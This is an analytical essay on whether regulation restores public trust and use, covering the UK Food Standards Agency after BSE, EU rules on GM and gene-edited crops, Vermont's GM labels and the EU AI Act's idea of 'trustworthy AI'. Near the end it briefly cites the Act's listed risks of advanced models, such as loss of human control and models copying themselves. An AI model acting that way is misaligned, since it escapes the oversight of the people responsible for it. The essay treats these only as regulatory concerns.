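Sir John Krebs, the FSA's first chairman, assessed its record in Science in Parliament (2005) as he left the post. He admitted that trust was "notoriously difficult to measure", but said that the agency's actions and way of working had begun to build confidence. He cited its annual surveys, in which trust had risen, and a 2003 Norwegian study in which Britain ranked first among six countries. The study was almost certainly the TRUSTINFOOD survey, which the Norwegian team coordinated.

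Krebs also cited an independent review by Baroness Dean, in which most of the 125 organisations and individuals who commented thought the agency had kept its promises. This is useful evidence about people who dealt with the agency, but they were a tiny and unusual part of the public. The agency's open meetings also reached few people directly. Between 50 and 100 people normally attended, and 1,800 watched Krebs's last one online. If openness changed the minds of millions, it must have done so mostly through journalists, campaigners and others the public listens to. Rothstein's study of the decision on sausage skins suggested the same.

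The weakness in Krebs's evidence is that several other things were changing in the same years, including the danger itself. Vets recorded about 8,000 cases of BSE in 1996, about 1,400 in 2000 and 225 in 2005. Deaths from vCJD peaked at 28 in 2000, the year the FSA opened, and had fallen to five by 2005. People had good reason to feel safer about beef whether or not they had heard of the FSA. Regulation was partly responsible, since controls on cattle feed and offal had cut infections. But the farm ministry had introduced those controls before the FSA existed, while trust in official statements was falling.

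Time may also have helped restore trust. Germany's own BSE crisis began only in late 2000. A survey soon afterwards found Germans much less confident about food than the British, whose crisis was already more than six years old. Both countries had reformed, so the British may have been more confident because they had had longer to forget. Germans may also have been more sceptical before the crisis, but the survey has no earlier data to test this.

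According to Times Higher Education, the TRUSTINFOOD report interpreted Britain's high score as a positive response to the measures taken after BSE and other food scares. The British were unusually likely to say that food had improved, which supports that reading. But interviewing people once is a poor way to measure how their trust has changed, and by Wales and colleagues' account, supermarkets may deserve as much credit as ministers. General trust in government could plausibly explain the fall in 2023, but it is hard to tell whether it explains the earlier growth in trust that Krebs saw, because the agency's early surveys did not compare the two kinds of trust.

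Krebs's cautious claim that the agency had begun to build confidence is defensible. The agency was well regarded within two years of opening, and no more than 2 per cent of the people who know its work have ever said in the Food and You 2 survey that they distrust it. An agency as secretive as the old ministry would probably not have done as well. The claim that the reform restored public trust in food is much weaker, because supermarkets, time and a shrinking epidemic could have produced the same figures.

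### A better test

A convincing test would ask the same people the same question before and after a reform, and compare their answers with those of people the reform did not affect. Britain's hygiene ratings offered a chance for something close to this. Inspectors score restaurants and other food businesses from 0 to 5, and each business receives a sticker showing its score. Wales has required businesses to display the sticker since November 2013 and Northern Ireland since October 2016, while England has only encouraged them to do so.

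If compulsory display of hygiene ratings raises trust, trust should have risen first in Wales, then in Northern Ireland, and least in England. Food prices, national news and the passage of time would have affected all three countries, so comparing them would largely rule out those explanations. But the Food and You 2 survey began in 2020, after the Welsh and Northern Irish display laws were in force, so it can't compare trust before and after them. In 2025, 72 per cent of people in Wales knew at least a bit about the scheme, compared with 66 per cent in Northern Ireland and 61 per cent in England. This suggests that people notice compulsory stickers, but it doesn't show that the stickers make them trust the kitchens more.

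Testing the adoption argument also requires data on what people bought. The FSA's research with Ipsos distinguishes low trust, which seldom changes people's overall eating habits, from active distrust, which is more likely to change what they buy. People have to eat, so trust in food as a whole may have little effect on how much they consume. Purchases of individual foods are a better test because shoppers can replace one food with another.

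### Whether beef sales recovered with trust

Shoppers could replace beef with chicken or pork, and in March 1996 many did. The government's National Food Survey shows that household beef purchases fell by about a sixth in 1996, regained roughly half of that loss in 1997, and returned to about their 1995 level by 2000. The recovery was less complete than these figures suggest, because beef had already been declining for a decade before the crisis. Exports fared far worse because foreign governments had closed the trade.

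Trust in the FSA cannot explain the half of lost purchases that returned in 1997, because the agency did not yet exist. Shoppers may have responded to the old ministry's stricter rules, to supermarkets' promises about their suppliers, or to lower prices, and some probably went back to their habits. Purchases were no higher in 1999, and the other half returned in 2000, the year the agency opened. That timing fits the argument that regulation increases adoption, but the ban on beef on the bone had ended only the previous December, and one year's data is not enough to separate the two effects. Purchases also rose even as yearly deaths from vCJD increased from 10 in 1996 to 28 in 2000.

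Returning to beef was nevertheless sensible. The people who died had almost certainly caught the disease years earlier, and by 1997 the government was keeping older cattle and the most infectious tissues out of food. Households had bought far more beef in 1989, when thousands of infected animals were entering the food supply and ministers were telling everyone it was safe.

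## Genetically modified food and rules meant to reassure

Shoppers who went back to beef after 1996 had always eaten it, but genetically modified (GM) food was new to them. Scientists make a GM crop by altering its genes in the laboratory, often by adding a gene from another species. Some GM maize, for example, has a bacterial gene that makes it produce its own insecticide. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and GM soya reached Europe that autumn, a few months after the British government linked BSE to human deaths.

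Ansell and Vogel (2005), in *The Contested Governance of European Food Safety*, argue that the BSE crisis caused trust in public authority to collapse, first in Britain and soon beyond it. Europeans began to dispute who should regulate food, on what basis, and with what rules. The EU responded to unease about GM food with very strict rules, which its officials said would build confidence.

### The rules of 2001 and 2003

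From 1998 the EU approved no new GM crops, although no law required the halt. Several member states refused to support any approval until the EU had better rules for labelling and tracing GM products, and they had enough votes to block the process. The EU therefore needed stricter rules to reopen the market, regardless of how much those rules improved safety.

The EU adopted Directive 2001/18 first. It requires anyone who wants to grow or sell a GM organism to assess that particular organism's environmental risks beforehand and to monitor its effects after release. In July 2001 the Commission proposed two further laws "in a bid to improve consumer confidence", according to CORDIS's *Research input helps Commission set new GMO labelling regulations*.

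Ministers adopted both regulations in July 2003, and Times Higher Education's *European legislative framework for GMOs is now in place* (2003) reprinted the Commission's explanation of them. A company makes a single application, and a crop that could be used as both food and animal feed must be approved for both uses or neither. EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, assesses the risk and publishes its opinion for comment. The Commission then drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it. Approvals last ten years. Every business that handles a GM product must tell the next business in the chain what it is selling and keep a record of this for five years, so that officials can withdraw the product if it turns out to be harmful.

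The new laws also required labels on more foods. Until then, a food needed a label only if a laboratory could find modified DNA or protein in it. From 2004, oil refined from GM soya needed one too, even if no trace of either remained. Ordinary food did not need a label if its accidental GM content was no more than 0.9 per cent.

Shoppers can learn from a label on refined oil that the soya was genetically modified, but they learn little about whether the oil is dangerous. The government made the rule stricter than food safety alone required because it also wanted to give people a choice and so win their confidence.

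### What officials promised

Margot Wallström, the environment commissioner, said the laws would "certainly help in building public confidence in new technologies". David Byrne, the commissioner for health and consumer protection, said they could "only enhance business and consumer confidence". Byrne also told reporters that the EU was letting GM food onto the market "but on our terms" (Carstens and Banks, 2003).

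Trade was another motive. The United States had just complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about the halt in approvals, and Byrne hoped the new rules would persuade the Americans to drop the case, according to Thurston (2003) of Agence France-Presse. US officials refused and said the rules would complicate matters.

Greenpeace welcomed the same labels for the opposite reason. It said in Scoop's *European Parliament Paves The Way For GMO-Free Europe* (2003) that they would let consumers "exercise their right to reject GMO food". A survey that the Commission published in December 2001 supported Greenpeace's prediction better than Byrne's. According to GMWatch's *Europe Completes Laws Governing Transgenic Food and Feed*, 94.6 per cent of people wanted the right to choose whether to eat GM food, and 70.9 per cent did not want it at all. At least 65 per cent must therefore have given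 both answers, so most of the people who wanted a choice did not want GM food.

### What followed

The EU approved a GM sweetcorn in May 2004, its first approval since 1998, and in 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the earlier halt had caused undue delay. The EU has since approved dozens of GM crops for import, mainly types of maize, soya, cotton and oilseed rape. The European Commission's *Plants section* lists new EFSA opinions on a soybean and an oilseed rape from the summer of 2026. But EFSA's assessments have persuaded neither the public nor enough governments. Member states have rarely reached the majority needed to accept or reject an application, so the Commission approves crops alone.

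European farmers grow hardly any GM crops. The only one with a lasting market is an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved in 1998, before the halt. Plantings peaked in 2013 at about 150,000 hectares, roughly 1 per cent of the EU's maize, and nearly all of them were in Spain. The chemical company BASF won approval for a GM potato for industrial starch in 2010 and stopped selling it in Europe two years later. In 2015 a new law allowed governments to ban farmers from growing a GM crop even after EFSA had found it safe. Seventeen countries and four regions used the law.

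Food with a GM label is rare in European shops, but GM animal feed is common. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soya beans and meal a year, most of it GM, and farmers feed it to pigs, poultry and cattle. The feed carries a GM label, but meat, milk and eggs from the animals don't need one. GM crops are therefore widely used in feed, where farmers compare prices, but very little in food that shoppers would see labelled.

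In the earlier illustration with 100 people, a strict rule raised the number of users from 40 to 60 when people overestimated the harm. That result depended on the rule cutting the harm people expected from 6 to 1. If the rule had cost just as much but reassured nobody, only 10 people would have used the product, compared with 40 without the rule. Most scientists consider approved GM foods safe to eat, so Europe's experience may be closer to the case where the rule reassures nobody.

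### Trust in regulators and opinions of GM food

The 2003 laws rested on the idea that people avoided GM food because they did not trust the system that regulated it. Surveys from the time seem to support that. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports interviews with 1,363 people in Britain in the summer of 2003, after a national public debate. It found that 85 per cent thought too little was known about the long-term health effects, and 79 per cent wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food. But the 79 per cent may include people who expected an independent regulator to keep GM food out, as well as people who would eat it once such a regulator existed.

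Poortinga and Pidgeon's 2004 survey found that bad news about GM food affected trust more than good news did. In 2005 they concluded that people's attitudes to GM food may shape their trust in its regulators, as well as the other way round. Someone who dislikes the idea of altering genes may distrust an agency because it keeps approving GM food.

Invented figures show why the direction of causation matters. Suppose that 40 people in 100 would eat GM food, and that 30 of those 40 trust the regulator, compared with 15 of the other 60. Two-thirds of the people who trust the regulator would then eat the food, but fewer than a fifth of those who don't. An official might calculate that winning the trust of 20 more people would add about ten customers. But if people distrust the regulator because they dislike the food, the official could win the trust of all 20 and still have only 40 people willing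 to eat it. A survey would give the same figures whichever way the causation ran.

Trust and public opinion may also influence each other, in which case a simple correlation overstates the effect of either one on the other. Kelley (2014), in *Beware of feedback effects among trust, risk and public opinion*, estimated that support for GM crops comes mainly from approval of their purposes in food and farming, that trust in scientific authorities also increases support, and that anxiety about risk reduces it. On this estimate, a regulator who earned more trust might increase support somewhat, but less than a crop with a purpose people valued would.

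### The labels in Vermont

A rule that takes effect in only some places offers better evidence than a correlation. Vermont was the only American state to enforce a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. From 1 July 2016, packaged food had to carry a plain statement such as "produced using genetic engineering". A federal law overrode Vermont's within weeks, but the labels stayed on packets for months.

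Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared people in Vermont with people in the rest of the country before and after the labels appeared. The 7,871 answers came from five pairs of surveys and were given on a scale from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning the strongest opposition or concern.

| Survey | Opposition in Vermont | Concern in the rest of the US |
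|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

Average opposition in Vermont fell from 3.85 before the labels to 3.62 after them, while opposition elsewhere rose from 3.23 to 3.27. Relative to the rest of the country, Vermont's score fell by 0.28 points, about 7 per cent of its starting level. The published headline figure, a 19 per cent fall, comes from a version of the analysis that allows Vermont and the other states to follow separate trends. Because opposition in Vermont was rising between surveys both before and after the labels, this version measures the drop against a rising trend and estimates it at 0.59 points. Kolodinsky and Lusk found a statistically significant fall in every version they tried.

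The result depends heavily on two surveys, the high one just before the labels and the low one just after. Between March 2014 and March 2017, Vermont's score fell from 3.74 to 3.72 and the national score did not change. Five surveys are too few to show whether the labels reversed a rise in opposition that would otherwise have continued, or whether opposition jumped before the law took effect and then settled back.

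The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters told telephone interviewers whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients in the food supply, while people in the national survey reported online how concerned they were that GM food was a health hazard. Comparing changes over time removes any constant gap between the two questions, but health news, for instance, could affect one answer more than the other. After the labels appeared, Vermonters were no more likely than before to report seeing information about genetic engineering. Kolodinsky and Lusk checked this to rule out the effect of publicity campaigns, but the result also raises doubt about how many people noticed the labels.

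The study did not measure purchases, and use had little room to grow because most American maize and soya was already GM and Vermonters had been eating these ingredients for years. The study does provide evidence against the fear that any label will act as a warning. Kolodinsky said in Purdue University's *Labeling decreases opposition to genetically engineered food* (2018) that "simple disclosure labels will not scare consumers away".

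Nobody knows why opposition fell. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that labels may give people a sense of control. Lusk also suggested to Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue, that shoppers who see the label on a favourite brand may decide that the ingredient must be all right if the company is happy with it. In that case, the trust came from the brand, as it may have with British supermarkets after BSE.

### Why Europe's labels did not bring sales

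European shoppers had little to gain from the first GM crops, which mostly saved farmers money or work. People won't buy a product they expect no benefit from, however safe the rules make it. One exception was a paste made from GM tomatoes, which two British supermarket chains, Sainsbury's and Safeway, began selling in 1996. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary paste, and it sold well until alarm about GM food grew. The chains withdrew it in 1999.

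Retailers' decisions probably mattered more than labels on the shelf. By 2003 some retailers and manufacturers had pledged to sell only products without GM ingredients. If one customer in ten would leave a supermarket over GM food and the other nine don't care, the supermarket does best to stock none, and the nine never get to show that they would have bought it. The 2003 rules were meant to let shoppers choose, but they made it easier for supermarkets to exclude GM food, because suppliers had to pass on records of what they were selling.

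National bans explain the scarcity of GM crops in EU fields better than the scarcity of GM food in EU shops. Six EU countries had banned GM cultivation by 2003, but food companies in those countries could still have used approved imports. A coalition of breeders and food businesses critical of GM crops, quoted in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, attributes the near absence of GM crops in Europe to opposition from consumers and the market.

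Vermont's experience does not show whether Europeans read the labels as warnings. In Vermont, the labels appeared on products that people already bought and would have had to make some effort to avoid. In a European shop, a single labelled tin among dozens of unlabelled ones would have looked like something to avoid. A company expecting that reaction would change its recipe before any shopper saw the label, so sales figures cannot show how shoppers would have reacted.

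The pledges and the first six national bans came before the 2003 rules, so the rules did not cause them. But the rules did not win those governments over, and many more banned GM crops under the 2015 law. The best defence of the rules is that without them the halt in approvals might have continued, and farmers would have lost access to newer GM feed. On that view, the strict rules increased use by giving reluctant governments a reason to reopen the approval system. They did very little to increase shoppers' confidence, which was the effect Byrne and Wallström had promised.

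### Lighter rules for gene-edited plants

Newer techniques let breeders change a plant's DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from a species it could not breed with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the 2001 rules covered such plants. The European Union's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) removes many of them from those rules. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

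The regulation creates two categories. A plant belongs to category 1 if its changes are of a type and number that could occur in nature or through conventional breeding. Officials check this within 30 working days, without a risk assessment, and the GM rules then no longer apply to the plant. Food made from it needs no label. Plants altered to tolerate herbicides or to produce a known insecticide always fall into category 2, along with more complex cases, and still need approval, tracing and labelling. Governments can still ban farmers from growing category 2 crops.

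Supporters argue that category 1 plants pose risks comparable to those of ordinary crops, so special rules for them are disproportionate. They also argue that nobody could enforce such rules, because a laboratory cannot tell an edited gene from an identical natural mutation. Euroseeds (2023), which represents the seed industry, linked this problem to whether consumers could rely on the labels. In 2003, however, the EU required labels on refined oil made from GM crops, even though laboratories could not identify the oil as GM, and relied on business records instead. Detection is harder for gene-edited plants, because tests may not identify even the seed, but the EU has chosen to treat this difficulty as a reason to drop the label.

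The third argument is economic. Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament* reported that an MEP who backed the law said Parliament had "chosen innovation, competitiveness, and food security". The regulation's stated aims include competitiveness as well as health and the environment. Officials who wanted GM food on the market defended stricter rules in 2003, while officials who want gene-edited crops on the market in 2026 defend lighter ones. The economic aim alone would have justified either policy, but the evidence on safety had grown in the meantime, and the exclusion of herbicide-tolerant plants suggests that lawmakers did weigh risks.

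The 2026 law still appeals to trust, but to justify helping organic farmers and others avoid the technology. Seed from category 1 plants must carry the label "NGT-1", and a public database will list every such plant. According to the preamble, this will "safeguard consumer trust". Shoppers can benefit only by buying from suppliers who avoid these plants.

Critics expect the lack of food labels to damage trust. Ingredients Network's *EU pushes ahead on ‘more innovative plant breeding’* (2026) quotes a warning of "a loss of trust" if lawmakers ignore consumers' wish for labels. ENSSER (2026), a network of scientists critical of the law, suggests consumers could draw up their own lists of products with and without GM ingredients, as they did in 2001. Slovakia and a group led by a German organic plant breeder have each asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia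 and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*.

England had already relaxed its own rules for gene-edited crops and did not require labels on food made from them. In June 2026 a High Court judge ruled that officials had wrongly advised ministers about their powers to require labelling and tracing (Case, 2026, *Minister misled on gene editing labelling rules*). The court scheduled a further hearing for November on what should follow from the ruling.

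The EU regulation calls for monitoring of whether consumers accept the new products, and the Commission must publish a first report within seven years of the first plants passing through the system. Sales will be poor evidence of acceptance, because shoppers who cannot tell which bread contains gene-edited wheat will buy it whether or not they accept the technology, as Europeans already do with meat from animals raised on GM soya.

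## The EU AI Act and the meaning of "trustworthy AI"

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) leaves most of the assessment of AI products to the companies that make them, whereas a public authority has to assess a GM food before anyone can sell it in the EU. The Act entered into force in August 2024, though a 2026 amendment postponed many of its main requirements. Officials describe AI that meets these requirements as "trustworthy", but the test is narrower than whether people have good reason to trust the product.

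### From guidelines to law

The term entered EU policy through a group of 52 experts that the Commission appointed in 2018. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) called trust the "bedrock of societies" and defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines were voluntary and set out seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability.

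The guidelines included a checklist, which more than 350 organisations tried out in the second half of 2019. The results helped the European Commission argue for a law. In its 2020 White Paper, the Commission reported that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, human oversight or the ability to trace a system's decisions. National governments had also begun to act separately. Denmark had a prototype "Data Ethics Seal", Malta had a voluntary certification scheme, and a German advisory body wanted five levels of regulation, from none to a complete ban. The Commission warned that differing national rules would damage trust, legal certainty and uptake.

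The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act kept the White Paper's twin objective of promoting uptake and addressing risks. Parliament and national governments changed much of the proposal over the next three years, but they kept that objective. Under Article 1 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), one purpose of the law is to improve the single market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The other is strong protection for people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Lawmakers repeated both aims in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs that explain their reasons, and in one they hoped to make the EU "a leader in the uptake of trustworthy AI".

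The White Paper argued that rules would create trust and that trust would speed up the use of AI. Trust has a smaller role in the Act. The recitals mention "the need to build trust", but Article 1 does not. The Digital Constitutionalist's *Beyond Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that the Act has no explicit policy goal concerning human trust. An official could therefore call the Act a success if companies complied and AI spread, whether or not people trusted AI more.

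### How the Act sets stringency

The Act's requirements for an AI system depend mainly on what it is used for. *The EU AI Act's Alignment within the European Union's Regulatory Framework* (Göksal, Solarte Vasquez and Chochia, 2024) describes four categories of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal.

The Act bans uses in the unacceptable category. Companies may not, for example, build face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. Police may not use live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. Anyone who breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

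Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. The first group covers AI in products that EU law already requires an independent body to check, such as lifts and many medical devices. The second covers uses in eight listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

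Software that ranks job applicants falls under employment. The company that makes it must assess its risks, use suitable data, keep technical documents and logs, and tell employers how to use it. It must make the software accurate and secure, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The company then checks its own work, signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. Companies can check their own systems in seven of the eight areas. Makers of biometric systems can do so only if they fully follow the EU's technical standards; otherwise an independent body must check their systems.

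Article 9 requires that the risk remaining after these measures "is judged to be acceptable". It does not specify who judges, and in practice the company decides. The company has to consider only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information. The 2021 proposal would have required companies to reduce risks as far as possible, the same standard that left medical device makers unsure when they could stop. The final law requires companies to reduce risks as far as technically feasible.

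Lawmakers also added an exemption that was not in the proposal. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. It can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, checks past human decisions for patterns, or prepares material for an assessment. Software that only puts CVs into a standard format would probably qualify, but software that profiles the applicants would not, because the Act always treats profiling in a listed area as high-risk. The company decides for itself whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons and register the system before selling it, but it has to show the reasons to the authorities only if they ask.

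The Commission can widen the conditions for this exemption only if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that the systems in question pose no significant risk, and can narrow them only if it has such evidence that the change is necessary to maintain protection. If nobody knows how dangerous a kind of system is, the conditions stay as lawmakers wrote them in 2024, even if they are too strict or too lax.

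Companies have also had little help in deciding what counts as a significant risk. The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. It released a draft of its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* only in May and accepted comments until 23 July. In the draft, the Commission called the high-risk category "limited and proportionate" and said the duties ensure that systems are "trustworthy, safe to use, and respect fundamental rights".

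The Act requires disclosure but no safety checks for limited-risk systems. For example, people must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must usually disclose that it is artificial. The Act imposes almost no duties for most other AI, such as spam filters.

### Acceptable risk as the test of trustworthiness

Laux and colleagues based their criticism of the Act on the wording of the 2021 proposal. The Commission described the banned uses as creating "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". It also wrote that companies should check high-risk systems before sale to ensure "a high level of trustworthiness". Together, these passages mean that a system counts as trustworthy once somebody has judged its risks acceptable. Laux and colleagues traced this idea to the 2019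 guidelines and did not find it in the White Paper. The guidelines' checklist includes a question for developers about whether a system makes "an unacceptable amount of inaccurate predictions".

A judgement that a risk is acceptable can hide a disagreement. Suppose the job software wrongly rejects 3 per cent of qualified applicants, while human recruiters wrongly reject 5 per cent of both men and women. The company might well find the software's risk acceptable. But if 200 of every 1,000 qualified applicants are women, and half of the 30 mistakes fall on them, the software wrongly rejects 7.5 per cent of the women, more than the recruiters did, and fewer than 2 per cent of the men. The Act requires the company to examine its data for this kind of bias, but no calculation can settle whether fewer mistakes overall make up for more mistakes about women.

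A company can also sell a product with a small risk and still not deserve trust. It might exaggerate the software's accuracy or hide applicants' complaints. It would then fail O'Neill's standard of competence, honesty and reliability, even if everyone agreed that the risk was acceptable.

Laux and colleagues then ask who makes the judgement. The proposal left it mainly to developers, on the ground that they knew more about their systems than a public authority would. Other critics had already objected that developers have a financial interest in the answer. Standards bodies also have a share in the judgement, because a company that follows the EU's technical standards is legally presumed to comply with the requirements they cover. Committees of technical experts, many from industry, write these standards, and their choice of how to measure errors influences which errors a company will notice.

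The proposal gave no defined role to the people affected by a system's decisions. Laux and colleagues call this approach paternalistic and say it conflicts with the 2019 guidelines, which intended transparency and accountability to help outsiders challenge a system. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* reports their view that including laypeople on a board that assesses AI risks could increase trust in the process.

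The final Act addresses part of this objection. Public bodies, and some private ones, must assess the effect on people's rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system. According to the recitals, they "could" involve representatives of the people affected, but they don't have to. People can complain to an authority and, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision. But lawmakers added an exemption for low-risk uses at the same time, and companies also judge for themselves whether a use qualifies.

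The Act may also rely on the trust it is meant to create, since it may reassure only people who already trust the EU and its regulators. If trust depends instead on people's general attitude to AI and how it affects them, an expert assessment before a system is sold will do little to build it.

Laux and colleagues also doubt that anyone can call a complex system trustworthy before it goes on the market. They think an organisation has to keep earning that description through checks, communication and accountability. This is a fair criticism of the CE mark, which a company applies before sale, but less so of the Act as a whole, which requires companies to manage risks throughout a system's life and to report serious incidents.

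Independent checks would not remove the difficulty, because a company that needs one chooses and pays the body that carries it out, so a lenient inspector may win more business. Even so, Laux and colleagues think people might reasonably see a company's willingness to submit to an outside check as a sign that it deserves trust. The Act does not require most companies to undergo such a check.

### What the research on trust had found

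Laux and colleagues reviewed the research to see whether a law like the AI Act could raise trust in public services that use AI. On 20 April 2022 they searched two databases and found 541 separate papers, 71 of which fitted their subject. Of these, 38 were mainly theoretical and 33 mainly empirical. Only 13 of the theoretical papers and nine of the empirical ones dealt with what makes citizens trust public institutions that use AI.

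The theoretical papers generally argued for involving the public and holding officials to account, though several expressed doubt that openness would raise trust. The experimental results were mixed. Yalcin and colleagues found that Americans trusted an algorithmic judge less than a human one and were less willing to bring a case before it, even though they expected it to be quicker and cheaper. Kennedy and colleagues found that people forecasting world events and crime gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to that of human experts. Knowing more about how the algorithm worked made little difference.

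Aoki's research in Japan poses the biggest problem for a general law. People trusted a government chatbot less on support for parents than on tax or sorting household waste. The Act lists none of these subjects as a high-risk area in itself, so its categories do not match the public's worries. In another of Aoki's studies, people trusted an AI-assisted care plan more if they knew that a human was still involved. Laux and colleagues warn that such an assurance could raise trust even if the human had little influence on the decision. A company could therefore satisfy the public with human oversight that did nothing for safety.

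None of the nine empirical studies in the review had participants from the EU, so the review cannot show that the Act will fail to build trust in Europe. It also leaves out banks, employers and other private users of AI. But it shows that the Commission could have cited little academic evidence for its expectation that regulation would make Europeans trust public services that use AI.

### The defence of the Act's wording

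Supporters of the Act can reply that uptake and protection are joint aims, and that neither has to serve the other. The job software shows why protection needs to be an aim of its own. Employers decide whether to buy the software, but applicants suffer from its mistakes, so employers could trust it completely and buy more of it while it treated applicants badly. A law that aimed only at uptake would give officials little reason to protect applicants. Because Article 1 also includes fundamental rights, officials have a reason to act even when better protection would not increase sales.

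The EU's treaties explain some of the market language. The EU can legislate only where a treaty gives it the power, and it based most of the AI Act on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws to make the single market work. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because the EU had exceeded its single-market powers. Lawmakers who want a safety law to survive a court challenge therefore have to show how it helps trade, and in the AI Act they warned that differing national rules would divide the market.

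This defence explains only why Article 1 of the AI Act mentions the single market. Lawmakers chose to mention uptake as well, since Article 114 of the treaty does not require a law to increase the use of anything. The EU also used it for a 2014 directive on cigarettes and other tobacco products, which removed obstacles to trade without trying to make people smoke more.

Regulating through the single market also limits how strict a national government can be. Member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems beyond the Act unless it explicitly allows them to. Since 2015, a government that distrusts EFSA's opinion of a GM crop has been able to ban farmers from growing it. The AI Act gives governments no similar general right to ban software when they distrust a company's assessment of it, though their inspectors can investigate a particular product.

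The Act's duties bind companies regardless of lawmakers' motives. A company cannot stop keeping logs by arguing that they do nothing to increase adoption. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, Smuha contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and recommendations that most regulators elsewhere have issued. Bryson, who advised on the Act from its earliest stages, calls it a "rock-solid piece of legislation" in *From Definition to Regulation* (2025). *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* is more favourable to the CE mark than Laux and colleagues are, partly because regulators oversee the process behind it.

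A law's purposes matter more where its wording is open to interpretation, because EU courts read laws in light of their purposes. Those in Article 1 of the AI Act include promoting the uptake of AI and protecting fundamental rights. The Act sets no numerical threshold for a "significant" risk, so a company could cite uptake to argue that a risk is not significant, and a rejected applicant could cite fundamental rights to argue that it is.

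The drafting history suggests that the aim of increasing uptake did not determine how strict the rules would be. Between 2021 and 2024, lawmakers kept that aim but tightened the rules in some places, by adding bans and the assessments of effects on people's rights, and loosened them in others, by adding the exemption and softening the duty to reduce risks. The European Union (2026) repeated the same pair of aims at the start of the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules.

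### The rules for the most advanced models

The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different jobs, such as writing, translating and programming, and which other companies can build products on. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 made that gap obvious, and lawmakers added a chapter on these models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model also poses "systemic risk", which the Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from others with an equivalent impact. The Commission is reviewing the threshold.

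Lawmakers listed the dangers they had in mind in Recital 110, including help with making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, interference with critical infrastructure, loss of human control, and models that copy themselves or train other models. For some high-risk uses, lawmakers already had evidence of harm. The White Paper had cited research on biased software for predicting reoffending, and on face-analysis programs that often mistook the gender of darker-skinned women but seldom that of lighter-skinned men. Most of the dangers in Recital 110 had no comparable record of harm. In Recital 111, lawmakers conceded that people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market, and treated computing power as only an approximate guide to those capabilities.

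In these recitals, lawmakers justified the duties by pointing to harm that was "actual or reasonably foreseeable" and, in Recital 114, to the need to identify and reduce risks and protect models from attack. They did not cite trust or uptake as reasons. Lawmakers did make the adoption argument in a nearby recital about general-purpose models as a whole, where they wanted simpler rules for small companies that would "not discourage the use of such models". But they did not suggest that people would use advanced models more if developers tested whether the models could help to build a weapon.

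| | High-risk systems | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| What brings them under the rules | The product or its intended use | The model's capabilities or reach, with computing power as a guide |
| Who decides whether the rules apply | The company, which can declare a listed use exempt | The Commission, which can reject a company's objection |
| Duties before release | Meet detailed requirements and judge the remaining risk acceptable | Test the model and reduce systemic risks |
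| Independent check before release | Only for some products and biometric systems | Not compulsory |
| Duties after release | Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Keep reducing risks, report serious incidents and guard against theft |
| Maximum fine for most breaches | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover | The same |

The rules for the most advanced models are harder to avoid. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception, but it has to persuade the Commission, whereas a maker of job software can exempt itself and keep its reasons on file. Releasing a model free of charge does not remove the duties.

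The rules are vaguer about what a company has to achieve. Article 55 requires developers to test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce systemic risks. It does not set a level of risk at which a company must keep a model off the market. Recital 114 refers to internal or independent external testing "as appropriate", so a developer may be able to do all the testing itself.

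Much of Article 55 is about finding out how large the danger is, which is a sensible precaution when nobody knows. MAFF at first chose not to make farmers report BSE, but AI developers have to test for danger and, under Recital 115, report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay. The authorities should therefore learn of some problems that a regulator worried about adoption might prefer not to know about.

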